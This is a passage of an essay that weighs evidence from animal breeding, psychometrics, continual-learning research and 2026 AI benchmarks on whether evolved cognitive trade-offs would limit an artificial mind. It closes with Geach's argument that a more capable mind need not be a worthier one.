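The best time to leave is after about 2.9 seconds, which gives a rate of 0.104 bushes a second. A forager who stays for ten seconds gets nearly every berry, but the rate drops to 0.067. Leaving after one second also gives a lower rate, 0.075.

A drug that made people more persistent would therefore help those who give up too soon and harm those who already have the balance right. Some experiments fit this prediction. Hills and Hertwig cite a study in which modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only in participants with lower IQs.

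The other reason is that a gain in one ability can harm another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces because people's expressions kept changing. He seems to have remembered each expression without picking out the features that stay the same. One case cannot prove that a vast memory causes this problem, but it illustrates why storage alone is not enough for learning.

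Hills and Hertwig add that if evolution has already found the best balance between two abilities, and both have diminishing returns, then improving one further loses more than it gains. This happens to the mind with 100 units of resources in the earlier example, which must give up 1.3 points in movement to gain one in mathematics. This is a reason to be careful with drugs, but it also counts against premise 7. If gains and losses always came to the same total, no balance would be better than any other, and shifting between them would lose nothing.

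### Competition inside one brain

In *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020) defend a view much closer to premise 7. They argue that brain networks compete for limited capacity, so improving one mental function should impair others. They call this a "net zero-sum framework", in which the overall change is always zero.

There is some good evidence that improving one mental ability can weaken another. In a 2013 experiment, Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh passed weak electric currents through people's skulls while they learned about numbers. Stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn but made their use of what they had learned less automatic. Stimulating another area did the reverse. Drugs can have similar effects. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) makes it easier to hold something in mind but harder to update it. Modafinil helps people who have missed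 sleep perform almost normally, but it also makes them overestimate how well they are doing.

These losses fall on the mind itself, as the trade-off argument requires. But nobody has measured the gains and losses on one scale and found them equal. Colzato and colleagues appeal to game theory for the idea that one party's gain is another's loss, but this is true only of zero-sum games. In other games, such as trade, both players can gain, so one would first have to show that the interaction between the brain's networks is zero-sum.

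They also warn that experimenters may miss a loss because it is too small to detect or because nobody tested the function that got worse. This is sensible advice, but it makes the zero-sum idea very hard to refute, because finding no loss would not count against it. A good night's sleep seems to be a counterexample. It improves attention, memory and mood together, and it takes eight hours of the day but doesn't weaken another mental ability.

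### Breeding cleverer fish and flies

Drugs and electric currents act on brains that have already grown. Researchers can breed animals for better brains to find out what disadvantages a better brain brings over an animal's whole life.

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies, a small tropical fish, for larger or smaller brains relative to body size. They couldn't weigh the brain of a living guppy, so they let each pair breed at least twice, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They compared each brain with the weight expected for a fish of that length. They then bred one line from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their size, and another from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest. According to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*,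 which used the same fish, the researchers repeated the procedure in three separate populations, each starting with 75 pairs.

After only two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by about 9% in brain size. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell two symbols from four to get food. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and had 19% fewer offspring in their first brood. The expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts smaller guts because brains and guts both use a lot of energy, so an animal that grows more of one may have to grow less of the other. Large-brained females also grew more slowly for their first ten weeks and did not make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently.

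The psychologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the number test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Later tests gave mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) put males in a maze with a female at the end, and the large-brained males learned the route faster. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and brain size did not predict which learning strategies they used.

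Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for learning ability itself. They offered flies two foods to lay eggs on, one of which contained bitter quinine. Several hours later they offered both foods without the quinine and bred the next generation from flies that still avoided the food that had been bitter. They repeated this for 51 generations. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies were markedly better at avoiding that food. They also did better when tested with new foods, so they had not simply evolved a dislike of one food.

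Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from the better-learning populations did worse when they had to compete with other larvae. This happened whether or not they ever used their ability to learn.

Such results call for caution because, as *Nematode mind* points out, two traits can be negatively related for reasons other than competition for resources. One is inbreeding, since small laboratory populations accumulate harmful genes. Mery and Kawecki checked for this by crossing the separate populations within each group, and the difference remained.

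In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), Burger, Kolß and colleagues found that flies bred for learning lived 15% shorter lives on average. Other flies, bred for long life, learned almost 40% less well than ordinary flies when young, but this difference disappeared with age.

Better brains came with smaller guts, slower growth, fewer young, weaker larvae and shorter lives in these animals, so a defender of the trade-off argument can fairly say that the animals lost something. But premise 7 is about domains in which one can compare minds. If digestion and fertility count as such domains, the argument compares whole animals, and a machine would score zero on both because it neither digests nor breeds. Few people would take that as evidence that the machine's mind was weak. If digestion and fertility don't count, the larger brains harmed the guppies' bodies but improved their minds, so the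 minds of the large-brained and small-brained guppies were not equal.

Even the harm to the body can be small. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary wasps and found no difference in lifespan, body fat, size or number of eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that the fast learners gradually lost their advantage once the researchers stopped selecting for it. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to propose the expensive-tissue hypothesis, is wary of extending the guppy result to other species, in which large brains may have different drawbacks.

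### Cleverness in the wild

Outside the laboratory, cleverer animals do not usually seem to survive or breed less successfully. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, covering 26 species, that tested animals' mental performance and then recorded how well they survived or bred. More than 70% of the 211 relationships reported between performance and success were not statistically significant, and most of the rest favoured the better performers. The review is weak evidence either way, because it did not check whether the studies were large enough to detect an effect, and 153 of the relationships came from birds.

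There are exceptions. In *The quick are the dead*, pheasants that were slow to give up a learned association survived longer after their release into the wild. Great tits that are good at solving problems lay more eggs but abandon their nests more readily when disturbed, so they raise no more young than other great tits, according to *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence...* (Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues, 2012). This is about the closest example in these studies of a gain and a loss that cancel, but they cancel only in the number of young raised, and the birds remain better at solving problems.

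Differences in food and health can explain why learning ability has drawbacks in flies but is mostly harmless or helpful in the wild. Biologists compare this to household spending. A family that spends more on its house has less to spend on its car, yet the families with the biggest houses often have the biggest cars too, because they are rich. Similarly, a well-fed or healthy animal can have both a better brain and a better body than its neighbours. Breeding experiments are more likely to reveal the trade-off because they push one trait as far as it will go while the food supply stays much the same.

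### Abilities that rise together

People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, as the blogger Kaura observed. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others and to be better at telling musical notes apart. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and found the same general pattern.

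One can work out what premise 7 would predict instead. Suppose psychologists measure *k* abilities, put them on scales with the same spread, and find that everyone has the same total. The total then has no variance, which is possible only if the average correlation between abilities is

−1 / (k − 1)

If ten abilities each have a standard deviation of 1, their average correlation would have to be about −0.11 for everyone to have the same total. If the correlations are all positive, the totals must differ, whatever positive weights the abilities are given. An average correlation of 0.3 would make the totals nearly twice as spread out as they would be if the abilities were unrelated (a standard deviation of √37 instead of √10).

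Psychologists disagree about the cause of the correlations. Spearman proposed a single general factor, *g*. Godfrey Thomson thought that each test draws on many small processes, some of which are shared with other tests. A more recent theory is that developing one ability helps develop others, as reading helps with history. The calculation does not depend on which theory is right.

A defender could reply that the tests leave out abilities in which high scorers do badly. This is possible, since most tests have right answers and few measure patience or the ability to comfort a friend. But those abilities would need a strong negative correlation with test scores for everyone's total ability to be equal, and researchers would have to show that such abilities exist.

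Comparisons between species show a similar pattern. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined many published experiments on primates and found that some groups did better than others across various tasks, with great apes near the top. In 2007 they reported that absolute brain size was the best predictor of this general ability. Brain size relative to the body, which the guppy experiments selected for, predicted it less well. An animal with a bigger body usually has more food and can support a bigger brain.

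### Macphail's hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, in either kind or amount. On his view, a goldfish, a pigeon and a monkey are equally intelligent.

His reason was that when a goldfish fails a test that a monkey passes, the goldfish may not have seen the shapes clearly, wanted the food enough or been able to make the required movement. Macphail held that researchers should assume there is no difference in intelligence until they have ruled out explanations like these. Doing so is hard, because nobody can be sure that a goldfish and a monkey are equally hungry.

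Most researchers have not accepted his conclusion, and Deaner's results are difficult to reconcile with it. One unfair test could put a species at a disadvantage, but many different tests are unlikely to all be unfair to the same species. It is still possible, since people design the tests, and apes may find them easier because their hands and eyes are much like ours. Michael Colombo and Damian Scarf argued in 2020 that psychologists still had not ruled out Macphail's alternative explanations.

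*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) identifies five basic designs of nervous systems, each of which made new kinds of thinking possible.

- A hydra has a net of nerves with no centre, which is enough for simple learning such as getting used to a repeated touch.
- A flatworm has a simple brain that combines information from several senses.
- An insect's brain feeds its outputs back into earlier stages, so it can keep something in mind and connect two events separated in time.
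- Most vertebrates have several such loops working in parallel, which lets them do different things with the same information at once.
- A human brain can also change how information flows through it to suit the task.

If this is right, an insect can learn things that a hydra cannot, and the researchers do not describe an equal loss to offset this gain. They think that each new design first spread because it was more efficient or robust, and that the new mental abilities came later.

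Their scheme weakens Macphail's hypothesis less than it might seem to, because he was writing only about non-human vertebrates, which all share the fourth design. But even if he was right that goldfish and monkeys are equally intelligent, his hypothesis gives little support to the trade-off argument. He thought non-human vertebrates were equal because they learn in the same way, not because their strengths and weaknesses cancel out, and he thought one new ability, language, had made people more intelligent than all of them.

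### When an evolved limit can be passed

Hills and Hertwig's question about why people are not already cleverer also applies to anyone who wants to build a better mind. In their 2009 essay *The Wisdom of Nature*, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned a version of it into a test for changes to the human body and brain. If a change would be an improvement, they said, one should ask why evolution has not made it. Unless there is a good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

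Evolution shaped the brain's trade-offs for conditions that no longer hold. A brain that needed more food would have endangered an ancestor who might starve, but it would be much less of a problem for someone today with a reliable food supply.

Evolution favours whatever leads to more descendants, which may not be what people want. Hundreds of millions of people, for example, use contraception to avoid having children.

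Evolution cannot reach some designs because it works by small steps, each of which has to be good enough to survive. The nerve fibres in a human eye run in front of the cells that detect light and leave a blind spot where they exit. An engineer would move the fibres behind those cells, as in an octopus, but evolution cannot redesign the eye from scratch.

All three answers apply to an artificial mind. As Kaura noted, it has no birth canal to fit through and does not have to run on as little energy as a brain. A machine may use power much less efficiently than a brain, but a building that draws one megawatt uses as much power as 50,000 brains at 20 watts each, which leaves a lot of room for waste. An artificial mind does not need to reproduce, so it does not have to divide its resources between thinking and raising young. Its designers can start again or copy part of one design into another,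 and not every intermediate version has to work.

This does not remove every trade-off. Griffin and colleagues list six types that occur in evolution, and they fare differently in a machine.

| Type of trade-off | Example in living things | In an artificial mind |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out finite resources | A plant can make many small seeds or fewer large ones | Remains, but engineers can enlarge the budget |
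| Conflict between functions | Harder bones are more brittle | Remains in cases such as speed against accuracy |
| Shared chemical pathways | Making more stress hormone can suppress reproduction | Disappears |
| One gene with several effects | A gene variant that may help reproduction early in life raises the risk of dementia later | Disappears, although changing one weight in a network can also affect several abilities |
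| Different environments | Dark skin protects against strong sun but makes less vitamin D in weak sun | Remains, unless the machine can change its settings |
| Sexual selection | A peacock's tail attracts mates and predators | Disappears |

The trade-offs that remain are mostly the ones Del Giudice and Crespi describe, and people face them too. So premise 6 still holds for an artificial mind on a fixed budget, but most of the drawbacks that held back guppies and flies do not apply to such a mind. The remaining trade-offs are unlikely to hold a machine at the level of a human brain, since that level was set partly by food and childbirth.

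This argument has two limits. Bostrom and Sandberg's test can show that evolution's failure to produce a better mind is not evidence against the possibility of one, but it does not show that anyone knows how to build one. Evolution has also had hundreds of millions of years to refine the brain, and a designer who starts from scratch loses those refinements as well as the flaws.

The second limit is that some machines have bodies. A robot that has to carry its own battery up a staircase must again work within a tight energy limit, and any power it uses for computing is unavailable for climbing. It could send hard problems by radio to a computer elsewhere, but the answer might arrive too late to keep it from falling.

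## How artificial systems and people learn and perform in 2026

An artificial mind need not have the limits that food and childbirth put on the brain. But premise 1 requires a machine that can keep learning without end, and nobody has built one. Most AI systems in use in 2026 had their weights fixed before release. If researchers train such a system further, it may lose some of what it had learned, and after enough training it may also get worse at learning anything new.

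### Why networks forget

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on new material overwrites old abilities. A network with two weights is enough to show how. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and both weights start at 0. In lesson A, both inputs are 1 and the right output is 2. Training raises the weights equally until each is 1, and the output is correct. In lesson B, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the right output is 0. The network outputs 1, so training lowers w₁ to 0. It leaves w₂ alone, because w₂ had no effect on the output. If the network now gets the inputs from lesson A again, it outputs 1 instead of 2.

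The network could have stored both lessons, since setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 2 gives the right output for each. It lost lesson A because nothing in lesson B showed that lesson A also used w₁. If training alternates between the lessons, w₂ rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, and approaches 2. So extra memory alone does not prevent forgetting, but reviewing old material does.

Large language models have the same problem. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, and a question might ask how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid. The final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts when the training repeated each fact in two fixed forms, and 46% when it used 24 varied examples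 of each fact.

How the model learned a fact hardly affected how long it retained that fact, which depended instead on how it was trained on later facts. After learning ten later facts in fixed forms, it correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact, compared with 44% to 48% after learning ten later facts from varied examples. In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, it still typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given the sentence stating that fact, so the fact was not completely lost. Something similar happens when people recognise a name they could not recall.

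Twenty facts are very few, so these results are a bad sign for a mind that is supposed to learn forever. But developers don't usually update real systems one odd fact at a time. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models on web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. Five of the six got better at questions about recent news, and five of the six got better at questions about older news. Average scores on thirteen standard tests changed by at most one point out of 100.

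Overlap between the collections of web pages explains much of the difference. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in the new collections had never appeared in an earlier one, so the models reviewed old material while learning new material, as in the alternating lessons.

The averages hide many changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about older news, the most improved model got 26.0% of the questions right that it had previously got wrong, and 9.3% wrong that it had previously got right. Some of that loss is probably chance, since a model that guessed on every question both times would go from right to wrong on a quarter of them. Still, Öncel and colleagues have good evidence that forgetting is manageable when an update resembles the original training, which is a much easier case than learning in a changing world.

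### Why networks stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things, even when it doesn't need to remember old ones. In the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used labelled photographs in 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats from houses. The tasks did not get harder, but the networks went from up to 88% accuracy on early tasks to doing about as well as a simple linear network, or worse, by the 2,000th.

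The damage builds up in steps.

1. A common kind of unit outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.
2. During long training, the weights leading into some units shift until the total is negative for nearly every example. Those units then output 0 nearly all the time.
3. A small change to the weights of such a unit makes no difference to the network's errors, so training no longer adjusts them.
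4. Other units become near copies of one another, and many weights grow large. The network has fewer distinct parts to build new abilities from.

In another experiment, a simulated robot shaped like an ant had to learn to walk. The task stayed the same, but the data the robot learned from changed as its movements changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt.

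Larger networks resisted this loss of plasticity better, though even the largest that Dohare and colleagues tested lost some. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, finds the units that contribute least and resets them to random starting values. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 for every 200 updates. A reset unit has no influence on the output at first, so it does not disturb what the network has learned, and the program does not reset it again until it has had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the experiments ran, up to 5,000 tasks with the photographs. A simpler method, which penalises large weights, also helped.

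Loss of plasticity therefore comes from the usual training methods, not from artificial networks as such. It is less clear whether the remedy works for the largest systems. In 2024 a systematic study of language models was not feasible because a single training run cost millions of dollars. In 2026 Öncel and colleagues found a hint of the problem in language models. Those that had trained on the most text for their size tended to learn the least from new text, though one model did not fit the pattern and the models also differed in other ways.

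Linear networks, which can only represent straight-line relationships, do not lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) suggests that a network needs enough linearity to stay plastic, but not so much that it can't represent complicated patterns. This apparent trade-off supports premise 6. People face something similar, since adults know far more than children but rarely learn a new language without an accent.

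### What a released system keeps

Even with fixed weights, a language model can use its context, which is the text available to it during a task, and notes stored outside the network. In November 2026, the context of many leading models could hold a million tokens (words and pieces of words), or about 750,000 English words. If a child hears 100 million words by the age of 13, that is about as many as the child hears in five weeks, on average.

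What a model keeps in its context can greatly affect its performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on a series of puzzle games. Under the official conditions, no leading model got past the first level of one of the games. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game, with no change to its weights, once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning in the context and compress old material when space ran short.

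So a system can learn within a task without any change to its weights. But once the context is gone, the system has only its notes, and notes preserve skills poorly. A person who could form no new memories might write "lean into the turn" in a notebook but would still have to relearn how to ride a bicycle every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories. Context and notes reduce the practical harm of that gap but don't close it.

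Developers have a reason to keep a model's weights fixed even where further learning would work. A released model collects test results, reviews by people who try to make it misbehave, and sometimes official approval. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that all of these apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, nobody knows whether the results still hold. A hospital would have the same problem with a surgeon whose training could change completely overnight. People impose this limit, so it does not show what a machine could learn without it.

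Some researchers have begun to let models alter themselves. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a team from six American universities gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, some graded mathematics answers and tools for running code. In the best session, the model raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, as they would need to for unlimited learning. By late November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication.

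### A world too big to finish learning

Even if engineers eliminated both forgetting and the loss of plasticity, a machine might never finish learning. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which is that in many problems the agent (the system that learns and acts) is vastly smaller than its environment. Faster computers would not necessarily help. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises their main argument, that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. For example, a trading program with a better computer faces other traders who also have better computers.

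A theorem in economics similarly implies that the advantage of a bigger memory depends on how much there is to remember. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) considers a decision-maker with limited memory who has to work out which of many possible states the world is in. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the world, the best possible decision-maker's losses shrink towards zero. If memory grows no faster than complexity, almost all the possible states end up having practically no influence on the decision-maker's choices. Under a further assumption, performance eventually gets worse even though memory keeps growing.

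Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, work out what limited capacity costs. They divide an agent's error in predicting the future into two parts:

error = forgetting + implasticity

Forgetting is the loss of useful information that an agent had, and implasticity is the failure to take in useful information that reached it. Information is useful only if it helps to predict what comes next, so a taxi driver who forgets last year's roadworks has lost nothing useful. A driver who refuses to learn new streets also forgets nothing, but makes more and more mistakes as the city changes. A language model with fixed weights and no notes has the same problem.

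Kumar and colleagues also describe worlds in which the smallest possible error is roughly proportional to 1/cᵏ, where c is the agent's capacity and k is a positive number that depends on the world. Cutting that error to a tenth takes ten times the capacity if k is 1, and a hundred times if k is one half. In both cases, more capacity always reduces the error but never eliminates it.

These results all assume that the agent is small. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) argues that any agent inside its world is limited, whatever its capacity. It builds on *Embedded Agency* (2019), in which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that an agent can't hold a complete model of its world, because that model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, in full detail.

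Lewandowski and colleagues picture the world as an endless computation. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. Simple as it is, the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could in principle be a learning agent. Such an agent has finitely many internal states, and some behaviour will always be beyond it. They then measure how well an agent goes on adapting, which they call interactivity:

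I = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's future behaviour, including what it observes. K(future | past) is the complexity of that same future when the past is already known. A clock scores close to zero because its future is simple to describe even without knowing its past. A million coin tosses also score close to zero, because knowing the earlier tosses does not shorten the description of the later ones. If a musician's next performance takes 10,000 bits to describe without knowing the earlier ones, but only 2,000 with them, the score is the difference, 8,000.

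The researchers prove that an agent's capacity limits this score, that more capacity allows a higher score, and that an agent seeking a high score does worse if it ever stops learning. The last result depends on the goal, since a machine that only has to boil water at seven every morning can soon stop learning. They call the link between their measure and adaptive ability speculative, and in their experiment the agent observed only its own actions.

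Even so, this argument is a serious problem for premise 1 as people usually state it, because it holds for a machine of any size. It is much less of a problem if "unlimited" means "vastly greater", since more capacity still brings more ability. The argument also applies to a brain, which is inside its world too.

### How much experience each needs

People learn language from far fewer words than machines do. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, sets its limit at 100 million words, roughly the most that a child has heard by the age of 13. The six models that Öncel and colleagues updated, all of them small, had originally trained on between 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 15,000 to 110,000 times as many words as the child has heard.

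The comparison changes if one counts everything the senses deliver. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather a billion bits a second, which comes to about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits over that time. Fifteen trillion tokens of text come to about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, less than a hundredth as much. But most of what the senses gather is repetitive, and children born blind miss most of it and still learn to talk. So the volume of sensation probably doesn't explain how children learn language from so few words.

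Evolution is a better explanation. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold less than a gigabyte, which is far too little to store trillions of words but plenty for instructions to build a good learner with suitable inductive biases. A child therefore starts with the results of a very long search, whereas a network has only random numbers and its designers' ideas to start from.

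If a company trains one model on 15 trillion tokens and runs a million copies, the training amounts to 15 million tokens per copy, which is less than a child hears. Copying makes training affordable, but the model still needs as many examples to learn. That is a problem where examples are scarce, as with a disease that appeared last week.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account the knowledge it started with. By this definition, a system that masters a game after ten attempts is more intelligent than one that reaches the same level after ten million, provided they started with the same knowledge. The number of tokens used in training therefore counts against a language model, but a trained model may then learn something new quickly, which would count in its favor.

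The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's work, are designed to measure that. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost, because a system that solves the same problem at lower cost has shown more intelligence. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model, in a run that cost $26,000.

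That score comes from the Standard harness, software that connects each model to the games under the same conditions and lets it carry forward notes it selects. On the same day, ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own context management, and it scored 99.9%. The lower score is the right one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models, but there is a good case for using the higher one to compare it with people, since they also use their own memories when they play.

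### Results by domain

Other tests have moved just as quickly, though few have a proper human baseline.

| Domain and test | Earlier AI result | Latest AI result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | None |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness) | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | People solve every game |
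| Software tasks (METR, 50% success) | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) | Built into the measure |
| Sorting parts in a car factory | No comparable figure | 96% (November 2026) | None |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In September 2026, the magazine QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The early score is not exactly comparable, because Epoch had since corrected or removed faulty problems. No group of people has taken the whole test, and it would be hard to find anyone to do so, since a specialist in one field might make no progress on problems from another. An individual mathematician would almost certainly score far lower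 than GPT-6 Astra, though the mathematicians who wrote the problems could presumably solve their own.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete each task, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks are too short, so it is unknown how far the newest models exceed that length.

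Most jobs require a success rate above 50%. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its 50% horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time) was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. If the same curve continues, its 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes. The 80% horizon is also growing, and in May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that it doubles about every four months. METR bases task lengths on the times of people who finished the task, so these horizons don't show how often people would have failed.

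In Moravec's landscape of human abilities, movement was one of the last that machines would match, and robots are still some way from matching it. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96%. At that rate, a line handling 1,000 parts an hour would have 40 failures an hour. This is impressive for a robot in a real factory, but sorting parts is a small portion of what a person's hands can do. A person can also tie a shoelace, carry a sleeping child upstairs and find a coin at the bottom of a bag without looking.

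The website Arena also rates AI systems, by having users vote between answers without knowing which models wrote them. It doesn't rate human contestants, so its ratings can only be used to compare machines with one another, which is how one can test the trade-off argument.

### Whether newer models lose what they gain

If premise 7 held for AI systems, a new model that gained in some domains would lose about as much in others. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, scores GPT-4 (2023) at 125.8, GPT-5 (2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (2026) at 167, so the total has clearly risen. But the index assumes that one number can describe a model, so larger gains elsewhere can hide a loss in one domain. It also measures only what the tests cover, which leaves out most physical skills.

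In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do. If every model had the same total score, the average correlation between the 12 tests would have to be slightly negative, about −0.09.

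This is strong evidence against premise 7 in the domains tested. It is hardly any evidence against premise 6, because the models had very different budgets and larger models generally did better.

Trade-offs are clearer among models of similar overall ability. In 2025 Epoch looked for the pattern that best explained the remaining differences between models after accounting for general ability. It found that some models were unusually good at working through tasks on their own but unusually weak at mathematics and interpreting images. Epoch called this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly.

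The Arena ratings for the last full week of November 2026, in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), have a similar pattern. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. In building web pages, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,822 and Gemini 4 Carbon was fourth with 1,769. On the usual formula, a lead of *d* points means that users prefer the leader's answer with probability

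1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Users would therefore prefer Gemini about 54% of the time in general use and Claude about 58% of the time for web pages. In the same month, PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on another overall index, so which model is better overall depends on how much weight each task gets.

One newer model even seems to have lost ground. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026 mainly for programming and multi-step reasoning, scored 1,482 points in the general ranking, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503. The gap is small, and IT之家 warns that the votes reflect taste and not ability. Still, such a gap is what one would expect if improving a model for one purpose made it slightly worse for another. But the later Claude Opus 5.5 was about level with Opus 4.6 in the general ranking and second for web pages.

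Training involves similar choices. One setting controls how strongly each example changes a model's weights. Öncel and colleagues found that the best value for learning recent facts differed about tenfold from the best value for keeping general abilities. With a sensible compromise, though, most of the models learned the new facts with almost no loss in their other scores.

So trade-offs among AI systems are real but small compared with the gains from one generation to the next. In this record, Premise 6 holds only for a fixed budget and a fixed state of engineering. Premise 7 does not fit the record at all for the abilities these tests measure.

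### A mixed profile at one date

By the end of 2026, machines had overtaken people at solving difficult, well-defined mathematical problems. They had nearly caught up on unfamiliar games when allowed to use their own memory systems. People still learned from much less language, kept learning for decades without retraining, and had a far wider range of physical skills.

This list does not by itself support the trade-off argument, because it has been changing quickly while the human brain has stayed the same. In March 2026 one could confidently list unfamiliar games as a human strength. By September that was doubtful, and no matching human advantage had appeared elsewhere. To support equality, one would need to see the total stay level as machines improve.

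A gap that is closing fast may also stop closing. Robots may need far more real-world practice than anyone can give them, and lasting memory may be harder to engineer than better scores.

The record also supports the superiority argument less than one might think from the scores. To get from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's staff designed and trained new models, with growing help from AI systems, and kept each model's weights fixed after release. Most of the progress from 2023 to 2026 therefore came from people and their tools learning to build better machines. A machine that kept learning for three years after its release and improved as much on its own would be much closer to what premise 1 describes.

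## Whether a more capable mind would be a better or worthier one

Test scores do not measure how much a mind is worth. Suppose an artificial mind has overtaken people in every domain, including movement, where people were still well ahead in 2026. It would be more capable however the domains were weighted. Premise 4 calls such a mind superior, but if "superior" means "of greater worth", the premise needs an argument that greater ability gives a mind greater worth.

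### Better as what

The philosopher Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), compared a red car with a good car. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by having one see that it is good and the other that it is a car, because what makes a car good depends on what cars are. Geach thought that "good" always works like this, so that nothing is simply good or bad, but only good or bad as a particular kind of thing.

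What "good" means, like what "big" means, depends on the noun it describes. A flea is an animal, but a big flea is not a big animal. Geach points out that a good chess move likewise need not be a good human act, since the player might have promised to let a sick child win. So even if a machine is a better mind because it learns and reasons better, it may not be a better being.

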